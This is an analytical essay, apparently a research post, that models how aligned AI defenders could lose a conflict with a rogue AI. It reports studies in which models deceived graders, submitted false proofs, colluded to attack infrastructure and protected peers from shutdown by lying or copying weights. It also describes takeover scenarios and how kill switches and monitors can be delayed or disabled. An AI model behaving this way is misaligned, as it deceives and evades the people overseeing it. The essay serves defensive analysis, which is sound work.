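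The Next Web and tbreak both report that the split appeared again in independent runs, so it is less likely to have been a fluke. However, all the runs used one model and one kind of reward. The agents were also competing for credit in mathematics, and nothing suggests that an agent willing to submit a false proof would be equally willing to help an enemy in a war.

### Protecting another model

In both cases, agents had to decide how to treat other agents' misconduct. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines the related question of whether a model will disobey its user to protect another model from shutdown.

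The study tested two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). All eight sometimes protected a peer model, for example by giving false answers, interfering with a shutdown or copying the peer's weights elsewhere. The highest rate was 99%, but that was for one combination of model, peer and behaviour, so it would be a poor estimate of how often a typical model does this.

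The models knew about the peer only from information about past dealings with it. They protected both cooperative and uncooperative peers, but protected cooperative ones more often. They also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present. Testing a defender alone may therefore not show how it would behave in a group.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a scenario in which one model had to grade others. In some cases it pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, then altered the scores or saved a peer's weights when it thought they weren't. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions never mentioned protecting anyone. Documents the model read during the task described its relationship with the peer.

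Those documents are also a reason for caution, because a short record of friendly cooperation followed by a threat to the friend is a familiar plot, and a language model may simply continue it. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) suggests that models may have absorbed human attitudes to loyalty from training text, or may be applying a rule against causing harm too broadly, so that it covers deleting a useful AI. It does not infer friendship or sentience from the models' behavior.

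These explanations predict different behaviour. If a model is overextending a rule against harm, it should protect a valuable database about as readily as a valuable AI. If it has learned loyalty to partners, its protection should depend more on whether the other AI has cooperated with it. The stronger protection of cooperative peers fits the loyalty explanation better. Neither explanation requires the model to favour AIs over humans in general.

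The DeepMind swarm is evidence against such general loyalty. Gemini 3 Pro was among the models that protected peers, but copies of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, publicly denounced other copies and demanded their disqualification. Losing credit for a proof is much less serious than deletion, and the two experiments differed in many other ways. Still, a modeller should not assume that copies always cover for each other.

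If defenders do cover for each other, their reasons make little difference to the aligned side. With the original payoffs, the threshold in the turncoat's rule drops from 40% to 0.7% if the only monitor is another model that conceals 99% of betrayals. None of the eight models is still at the frontier, so anyone using such a concealment rate should first measure it in the models that will do the monitoring.

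### Why many objected in one case and nobody reported in the other

Both groups had clear instructions. OpenAI's agents knew they were supposed to use only the named flaw, and DeepMind's knew they were not supposed to cheat. Several other differences could explain the contrast.

| | OpenAI's agents | DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | Those that had found a forbidden message board | Everyone in the experiment |
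| Effect of one agent's cheating on others | It could help them | It took problems away from them |
| Way to reach humans | None that the agents could see | A complaints channel that nobody was reading |
| Training to work with other agents | Included in the main model's training | No special training reported |
| Agents that joined in | About 700 of 1,200 | 14 of 100 |
| Agents that objected | A few refused or held back | 24 of 100 |

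The selection of agents is probably the most important difference for anyone using the numbers. OpenAI found 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents there had failed at a difficult or impossible task and kept looking for a way around it. Using the board also broke a rule, so reporting the attack would have exposed the agents' own conduct.

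The incentives also differed. A method for fooling OpenAI's grader would have worked for every agent, so agents had reason to share what they found. In DeepMind's experiment, agents that cheated took problems away from honest ones, so some of the whistleblowers may have been complaining about losing unfairly. Their reports would be no less useful to the organisers, but such reports might stop if cheating benefited the whole group, as a deal with the rogue side could benefit a whole lineage.

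Having a complaints channel probably mattered as well. DeepMind's agents had a tool labelled for complaints and used it. At least one of OpenAI's agents considered notifying somebody but gave up because it could see no user to tell. Developers could test this explanation by repeating an experiment with and without a complaints channel, since adding one takes little work.

DeepMind's researchers emphasise the openness of their shared library and messages. According to tbreak, they contrast it with recent cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and few dissented. This openness let honest agents discover the false proofs. But every agent on OpenAI's board could also read what the others were doing, and this mostly drew them into the attack. Being visible to other agents may therefore matter less than whether agents believe a human will see the evidence and act on it.

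The counts also measure different things. DeepMind's 24% includes agents that warned only other agents or stopped working. OpenAI's three to six agents are those that considered telling a human or otherwise reporting the misconduct outside the group. Counting every refusal, veto and expression of doubt would raise OpenAI's number, though Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. DeepMind's agents still objected far more, but the difference is smaller than comparing 24% with zero suggests.

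The models also came from different companies. OpenAI says it trained its research model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. During training, some agents learned to use improvised channels when the official collaboration tool was switched off, and received rewards for tasks they solved that way. Nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from the models and how much from the set-up without running both models in both situations.

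### Two readings of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI describes the attack as misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario, caused by a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers that drew agents away from their goal. In this reading, the agents were trying to pass a test and went much too far. OpenAI had inadvertently taught them to do this by sometimes rewarding them during training for finding a hidden answer or using a tool that was supposed to be out of reach.

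Several findings fit this explanation. The agents falsified records to deceive an automatic grader and seldom discussed hiding anything from people. Nearly all of those that joined the attack were looking for information about the grader. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when their tasks were harder and they had more time to think. In a test it built after the incident, models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 in some cases when they ran with the instructions and controls of a commercial product.

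A reduction of that size would be valuable, but an operator with many copies would still have a problem. If it had applied exactly to this incident, there would have been seven attackers instead of 700. Seven agents might not have managed the attack, which depended on many agents sharing their discoveries, but they could still have left a way in for others.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, reached a far more alarming conclusion in a personal assessment. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved one agent altering a test or opening an answer file. In a later incident, over 1,000 agents worked together on projects that continued after individual agents were gone. Cotra judged that this was more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

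Cotra worries that after another jump of that size, agents might try to maintain a hidden group of copies running on the AI company's compute. They could draw newer and more capable models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company would be handing more of its work to the same models. If governments and armies also came to depend on them, the group could eventually seize power. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step, establishing the hidden group, by about the end of February 2027.

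Cotra accepts that these agents were not trying very hard to hide or pursuing a long-term plan. Cotra and OpenAI therefore disagree less about what happened in July than about how easily similar agents could acquire larger aims. OpenAI does not treat the incident as trivial either. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, quotes it as calling the incident a "warning shot".

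Some agents ended their runs early so that the group could learn something, which is hard to explain if they were only pursuing their own tasks. But many of these volunteers expected to fail anyway, and OpenAI had rewarded collaboration in training, so their sacrifices may reflect a habit of teamwork more than a shared ambition. Clark reports another case of teamwork, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki in June, mainly to help each other with a research task.

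Even the modest reading is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on AI defenders, because an agent that cares only about its score has no loyalty to the side that set the task. If a rogue system offered a struggling defender a way to make its work look successful, the defender might accept without wanting the rogue side to win. Deliberate switching is more likely in the long run under Cotra's reading, but under OpenAI's a defender could still accept a bargain without recognising that it was changing sides.

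### Using the figures in a model

None of these agents was defending anyone or had to consider which side should win, so the figures do not give the probability that a defender would change sides. Using them as that probability can produce almost any result, depending on which agents are counted in the denominator. The next table applies four possible rates to the 90:10 contest, with full switching and m = 2. The first rate assumes that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a low interpretation of "tens of thousands".

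| Rate used as the share that switches | Share | Aligned side's chance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attackers among all agents launched | 3.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepMind: cheats among all agents | 14% | 92.1% |
| DeepMind: cheats among agents that knew of the flaw | 37% | 63.4% |
| OpenAI: attackers among agents already on the board | 90% | 1.0% |

The first and last rows describe the same attack. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the board, so they had no opportunity to refuse, and the agents on the board were an unusual group. A modeller therefore needs separate numbers for the share of defenders that an invitation to switch would reach and the share of those that would accept it. The aligned side may be able to control how many defenders the invitation reaches by limiting contact between them, even if it cannot change how many of those would accept.

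The cases are more useful as evidence about speed. On July 11, participation on OpenAI's board rose from about 20% to over 90% in probably around ten hours. With no recovery, the equation for the spread of capture gives a β of about 0.35 an hour. To stop such growth, the aligned side would have to win back at least 35% of the participating agents every hour, but OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until nine days later. The estimate is rough because the equation assumes that agents meet at random, whereas these agents joined after reading about a success on a shared board, which is closer to a cascade.

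The two cases also bear on Drexler's hope that a plot will fail if any one participant reports it. None of the 1,200 agents told a human. If each had independently had even a 1% chance of doing so, at least one report would have been almost certain, so their chance of reporting must have been far below 1%, or their choices must have been strongly correlated, or both. OpenAI's agents had neither the diversity nor the rewards for exposing faults that Drexler recommends. DeepMind's agents were also copies of one model, but many spoke up, so diversity may not be essential if agents have a reason to object and somewhere to complain.

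Their disagreement also shows that copies of one model do not always act as a single unit. Although they had the same weights, about three in five of those that noticed the flaw objected and the rest cheated. Their personas, their recent experience and chance could all have contributed. In such a situation, the effective number of independent defenders would be well above one per lineage. On OpenAI's board, more than nine in ten agents made the same choice, but one event is not enough to tell whether the agents influenced each other or were each very likely to join anyway. Repeating the situation many times would show which, because if their choices were strongly correlated, nearly all the copies would join in some runs and hardly any in others.

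It is also unclear which of the three causes of lost compute these agents represent. Those that followed another agent's assignment resemble captured defenders, since a message redirected them. OpenAI's account of what its training had rewarded suggests latent misalignment. The converts in DeepMind's experiment, which changed their minds after seeing that cheating worked, come closest to turncoats. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group may lack its members' safety properties. A developer that tests each defender alone could therefore miss all three kinds of failure. To estimate how many defenders would follow others in breaking the rules, the developer would need to observe them in groups where some members already do so.

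## Combining the parts, comparing defences and checking the result

A defender that follows others in breaking the rules may be following copies that an intruder has already captured. One cause of lost compute can therefore trigger another, so a modeller who calculates the loss from each cause separately can badly underestimate the total.

### Assembling one model

The parts fit together in roughly the order in which they would act:

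1. Set the two sides' starting shares, counting each defender by the compute it can stop or redirect.
2. Let each lineage fail as a whole with probability p. Carry out the remaining steps once for every possible number of failures.
3. Let capture and recovery continue until the rogue side's share settles.
4. Work out the rogue side's chance of winning and compare it with the switching threshold of each remaining lineage. If any lineage leaves, go back to step 3.
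5. Put the final shares into the contest formula, then average the results, weighting each number of failures by its probability.

Suppose the aligned side runs its 90 units on five equal lineages, with p = 0.1 and m = 2. Capture is slow (β = 0.1) and recovery is fast (γ = 0.5). The aligned side can recover only units captured from loyal lineages, since restarted copies of a failed lineage would switch again. Each loyal lineage leaves if it puts the chance of a rogue victory above 15%. The payoffs used earlier give that threshold if a victorious aligned side would identify slightly more than a quarter of the turncoats.

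If one lineage fails, the rogue side's share rises from 10% to 28%, which gives it a 13.1% chance of winning. That is below the threshold, so the failure alone would not lead any other lineage to switch. But capture then raises the rogue share to 32.4% and its chance of winning to 18.7%, and the four loyal lineages all switch.

| Parts included | Aligned side's chance |
|---|---|
| Starting shares only | 98.8% |
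| Shares and lineage failure | 91.2% |
| Shares, lineage failure and capture | 88.3% |
| Shares, lineage failure and thresholds | 86.8% |
| All of them | 57.9% |

When added to lineage failure, capture alone lowers the aligned side's chance of winning by 3.0 percentage points, and threshold switching alone lowers it by 4.4. Adding both lowers it by 33.3 points, because a single failed lineage is then enough to lose the war, and at least one lineage fails in 41% of conflicts.

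### Which parts to leave out

Every part of the model needs numbers, but none exist for some parts. Leaving a part out amounts to assuming that it never happens, so a modeller who does this should state that assumption.

Threshold switching should usually be the first part dropped from the combined model, because its payoffs are guesses and small changes in the thresholds can move the result by tens of percentage points. Reporting it as a separate scenario (57.9% with switching, 88.3% without) is better than blending it into one figure. Switching also matters less when the contest is very decisive. If the larger side always wins and defenders know the shares, the rogue side has no chance until it is ahead, and by then the aligned side has already lost. Switching can still matter in such a contest if a rumour makes every lineage expect the others to leave.

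Capture is easier to support with evidence, since developers measure how often hostile text hijacks their agents. A modeller can test capture at a high and a low value of β, and can leave it out if the fighting would end before hostile messages had time to spread.

Nobody knows p either, but the model should still include lineage failure, because an owner can count the lineages, measure the compute each one runs on, and easily try several values of p. The smallest model worth using therefore has starting shares, whole-lineage failure and the contest, and it is enough to compare some defences.

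### One lineage, five lineages and a cut-off

This example again uses the 90:10 split and assumes that lineages are independent and the larger side always wins. The aligned side can spread its compute over several lineages, as in the earlier comparison of one with five. It can also build a cut-off that stops switched compute at once, so that the rogue side can use none of it (k = 0). The table shows the chance that the aligned side loses.

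| Defence | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage | 10% | 60% |
| One lineage and a cut-off | 10% | 60% |
| Five lineages | 0.86% | 68% |
| Five lineages and a cut-off | 0.001% | 7.8% |

With one lineage, the cut-off does not stop the rogue side from winning. It keeps the 90 units away from the rogue side, but the aligned side then has no compute, so the rogue side's original 10 units are enough.

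With five lineages and no cut-off, the aligned side needs at least three to stay loyal, so diversity helps only if each one is likely to stay. With the cut-off, one loyal lineage is enough because its 18 units beat 10, so the aligned side loses only if all five fail. The probability of that is 0.1⁵ at p = 0.1 and 0.6⁵ at p = 0.6.

This works only if each lineage is larger than the rogue side's own force. Ten lineages of 9 units each would need two survivors.

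A real cut-off would miss some betrayals. Suppose it independently catches a fixed share of the lineages that switch:

| Share of switched lineages that the cut-off stops | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 68% |
| Half | 0.45% | 49% |
| Nine in ten | 0.04% | 18% |
| All | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Half is not too pessimistic a figure, since Anthropic's monitors missed half of the simulated attacks in the company's own test. If one monitoring system watches every lineage, the misses may also occur together. In that case, at p = 0.1, the cut-off that works nine times in ten leaves a 0.09% risk instead of 0.04%.

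False alarms do little harm. If the cut-off catches every betrayal but also stops one loyal lineage in twenty by mistake, the risk at p = 0.1 is only 0.006%. Even if it wrongly stops three loyal lineages in ten, the risk is 0.69%, slightly lower than with no cut-off. A side with a large lead can tolerate losing loyal compute but not handing compute to the other side, so its operators should stop a suspect defender first and investigate afterwards. They would need to be more careful with a defender whose sudden shutdown could itself cause a disaster, such as one running a power grid.

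### A cause that reaches every lineage

All of these figures assume that the lineages fail independently. Now let some shared cause, such as a poisoned document in everybody's training data, turn all five lineages in 5% of conflicts. To keep each lineage's total risk at 10%, its independent risk in the other 95% of conflicts has to be 5.26%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10. Without a cut-off, the aligned side loses with probability:

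0.05 + 0.95 × 0.13% = 5.1%

Here 0.13% is the chance that at least three of five lineages switch independently. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause, and adding lineages cannot reduce that part. A perfect cut-off only lowers the total to 5.0%, because the shared cause leaves no loyal lineages for it to protect.

An owner who tests each lineage separately would see the same 10% whether or not this shared cause exists, but the two situations call for very different spending. When it exists, halving each lineage's independent risk reduces the chance of losing from 5.13% to 5.02%, while halving the probability of the shared cause reduces that chance to 2.6%.

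The cut-off becomes useful again if the aligned side keeps some defences that the shared cause can't turn. Suppose it sets aside 12 of its 90 units for ordinary software that no AI model controls. If the shared cause then turns every lineage, the aligned side is ahead by 12 to 10 with a cut-off and behind by 12 to 88 without one. This assumes that ordinary software is as effective per unit as the rogue AI, which is generous, so a real reserve would have to be larger. An older model kept offline might also work, if its owners had good reason to think that the cause could not affect it.

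### What a cut-off needs

Cutting off a system that has changed sides requires somebody to notice the betrayal and quickly stop its compute, using equipment the system does not control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, describes layers of safeguards that are meant to back each other up, including a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

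凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model sends Control Room the job's identity. The next time that job requests model output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. Stored copies of earlier permissions can delay the refusal by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring program decides to act. An incident on September 20, before OpenAI announced the system, shows how much time can pass before and after that decision. An agent in training found a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes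 later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

We can put these delays into the capture equation. Suppose one lineage has switched, so the rogue side has 28% of the compute. Suppose also that it captures more at the pace of July's attack on Hugging Face (a β of about 0.35 an hour), with no recovery. In 35 seconds its share grows to 28.1%. In about 16 minutes, the time September's alert and acknowledgement plus a 35-second stop would have taken, it reaches 29.9%. In the 2.7 hours that the agent had, it reaches 50%.

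A fast stop is therefore valuable, but most of the remaining delay comes from detection. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, about 50 times as long as the stop takes. The target applies only to misconduct that the monitors recognise. In July, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents.

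Monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the systems being monitored. If the aligned side monitored all its defenders, 75 of its 90 units would do the fighting and 15 would watch them. Each of five lineages would then have 15 working units, more than the rogue side's 10, so the aligned side would still lose only if all five failed. At m = 2, with no defenders switching sides, moving those 15 units to monitoring would lower its chance of winning from 98.8% to 98.3%.

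Detection is little use if nobody can act on it. In DeepMind's swarm, many agents recognised the cheating but had no means of stopping it. Clark reports that the researchers now recommend "graduated sanctioning", which would let a group place mild restrictions on an offender and tighten them if necessary. That seems a sensible addition for minor misconduct, but a defender that has changed sides could use the intermediate steps to prepare.

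Control Room works largely independently of the job it stops. The Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI enforces the stop where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns.

That default prevents a rogue system from escaping a stop by disabling the switch, but it also lets an intruder idle every loyal defender at once. If one switch covered all five lineages and an intruder disabled it, the aligned side would have no active units against the rogue side's 10. At p = 0.1, a shared cut-off does more harm than good if the chance of this is above roughly 0.9%. At p = 0.6, that threshold rises to 66%. Giving each lineage its own cut-off would limit the damage, since disabling one would idle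 only 18 units.

OpenAI's 35-second figure also applies only to the company's research jobs, which Control Room covers. When employees use a model in their everyday work, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Public services have separate shutdown arrangements. Cutting off a model's output does not stop programs that the model has already launched on other machines, or copies that run from stolen weights elsewhere. The figure shows that an owner can quickly silence a model on hardware the owner fully controls, but not that an alliance of companies and governments could do the same across all their data centres during a war.

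### What diversity costs

More lineages mean more development teams, suppliers, update servers and credentials, and an intruder may need to compromise only one of them. Suppose each lineage, including the first, adds a 1% chance that an intruder breaks in through its entry points and reaches the whole aligned side. At p = 0.1, the total risk of losing is 10.9% with one lineage, 5.7% with three or five, and 7.0% with seven. The best number of lineages is then fairly small. It would be larger if the owners kept the lineages' networks apart, so that a break-in at one could not spread to the rest.

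Some of the lineages will also be worse than the best one. If four of the five are half as effective per unit, the aligned side's force is worth 54 units instead of 90. At p = 0.1, its chance of defeat is 3.8%, compared with 0.86% for five equally good lineages and 10% for the best lineage alone. A perfect cut-off would lower the 3.8% to 0.04%. Weak lineages therefore still reduce the risk of defeat, but much less without a cut-off, because the aligned side is then defeated if it loses the strong lineage and any weak one.

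Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) raises the same problem in a different setting. It proposes that every spacecraft sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent guardian. The guardian would stay more powerful than the settlers and prevent them from seizing other people's resources, causing suffering on a huge scale or destroying the universe. Forethought admits that identical guardians would be "a single point of vulnerability", because they would all share any bug. But it adds that using more designs makes it more likely that one of them is flawed, and a single flawed guardian might let its star system destroy everything within reach.

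Whether diversity helps depends on how many failures the defenders can survive. If each design has an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw, at least one of five designs is flawed 41% of the time. Using five designs is about four times as dangerous as using one if a single failure can ruin everyone. But if a failure ruins only the star system that the guardian protects, diversity saves most of the other systems.

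The 90:10 contest is closer to the second case, because the aligned side survives the loss of any two of five lineages. But some defenders could be like Forethought's guardians, such as a system that protects a laboratory's stock of dangerous viruses or holds the master credentials for every data centre. Choosing one of the five lineages at random for such a post wouldn't reduce its risk. Requiring two lineages to approve each dangerous action might be better. At p = 0.1, both would be disloyal 1% of the time if they were independent. However, either could then block an urgent action.

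### Conflicts that develop over time

Economists who use contest models accept that these models handle changing conflicts badly. In *Conflict persistence and the role of third-party interventions*, Chang, Sanders and Walia (2010) review several models of civil war and explain that the curved shape of a contest success function makes it difficult or impossible to solve a model in which the contest repeats. The models they discuss therefore usually assume that each side looks only one period ahead, and can't be used to predict how long a peace would last. In one of these models, a war never ends if the two sides value power about equally, which a formula that always produces a winner can't represent.

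The order of events can also matter. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, analyse conflicts made up of a series of battles. A lucky early win often discourages the side that falls behind, which then fights less hard and falls further behind. In a best-of-three contest between equals, with m = 1 in each battle, the winner of the first battle would win overall 75% of the time if both sides always fought equally hard. When each side chooses its effort, the figure rises to 87.5%, because the leader has three times as much to gain from the second battle as its opponent and so puts in three times the effort.

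A rogue AI might not be discouraged by falling behind. Deng and colleagues cite a model by Gelder in which the side that is behind can greatly outperform the leader if losing brings a severe penalty, and deletion or retraining might count as one. A human side facing extinction would also have strong reason to keep fighting. These possibilities can all begin with the same compute shares, so the one-shot formula gives the same result for each.

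The combined model above partly addresses the objection. It updates the shares step by step, and a computer can run it even though nobody could solve it on paper. But its defenders react only to the current odds rather than planning several steps ahead, and the rogue side doesn't save its best attack for when the aligned side is weakest. Adding such plans would bring back the difficulty that Chang and colleagues describe.

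They nevertheless think that each simple model can give a reasonable description of one aspect of war. A simple model can also reveal an assumption that a verbal argument hides. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. Their basic model converts everything into time, so computing power and other resources count only through their effect on how long each step takes. The first power-seeking AI defeats the second if:

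attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is the time between the start of the first AI's development and the start of the second's. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready 12 days early and survives. With a lag of 60 days it would lose. If both AIs take equally long to grow from creation to the point where they can attack or defend, that period doesn't affect the result, because it appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list equal growth periods among their assumptions and discuss what happens without that condition.

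A similar inequality applies to a cut-off, which works if detecting a betrayal, deciding to respond and stopping the compute take less time than the switched system needs to secure its own power and network. The inequality doesn't include shares of compute, so an aligned side with 99% of the compute could still be too slow.

### Checks for any such model

Anyone who reads that the side with more compute will probably win can test the claim with six questions:

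- What unit switches: a copy, a data centre, an owner or a lineage?
- Does the model add switched compute to the other side, or only subtract it from the aligned side?
- What correlation does it assume between the units?
- How decisive is the contest?
- Where does each number come from?
- Does the conclusion survive a change in each answer?

The next table changes one answer at a time, starting from five independent lineages with p = 0.1, full switching and a larger side that always wins. In this starting case, the aligned side loses 0.86% of the time.

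| Change | Chance of losing |
|---|---|
| A thousand copies switch independently, instead of whole lineages | Almost zero |
| Switched compute only idles | 0.001% |
| A shared cause turns all the lineages in 5% of conflicts | 5.1% |
| The contest is less decisive (m = 2) | 8.8% |
| All the compute runs on one lineage | 10% |
| Each lineage has a 60% chance of switching | 68% |

Someone who counts every copy as an independent defender assumes, without saying so, that copies don't tend to fail together, and will conclude that the aligned side is almost perfectly safe.

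Researchers have measured some of these quantities only in other settings, so the source of each number matters. Owners can count chips. Hijacking tests give a rough β for particular attackers, and recoveries from real incidents give a few values of γ. Estimates of correlation come from wrong answers on exams, which may have little to do with betrayal. The p in these examples was not measured. Modellers should label such numbers as assumptions and avoid decimal places that make them look more certain than they are.

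Comparisons between defences are often less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the estimated chance of winning is, but they also need checking. Five lineages do no better than one at m = 1 and do worse at p = 0.6. Adding a perfect cut-off to five lineages still helps in both cases, but it helps very little when a shared cause accounts for most of the risk.

It also helps to change two answers at once. At p = 0.6, a cut-off does not reduce the risk for an aligned side with one lineage, and moving from one lineage to five without a cut-off raises the risk from 60% to 68%. A modeller who tried each defence separately would reject both, although together they reduce the risk to 7.8%.
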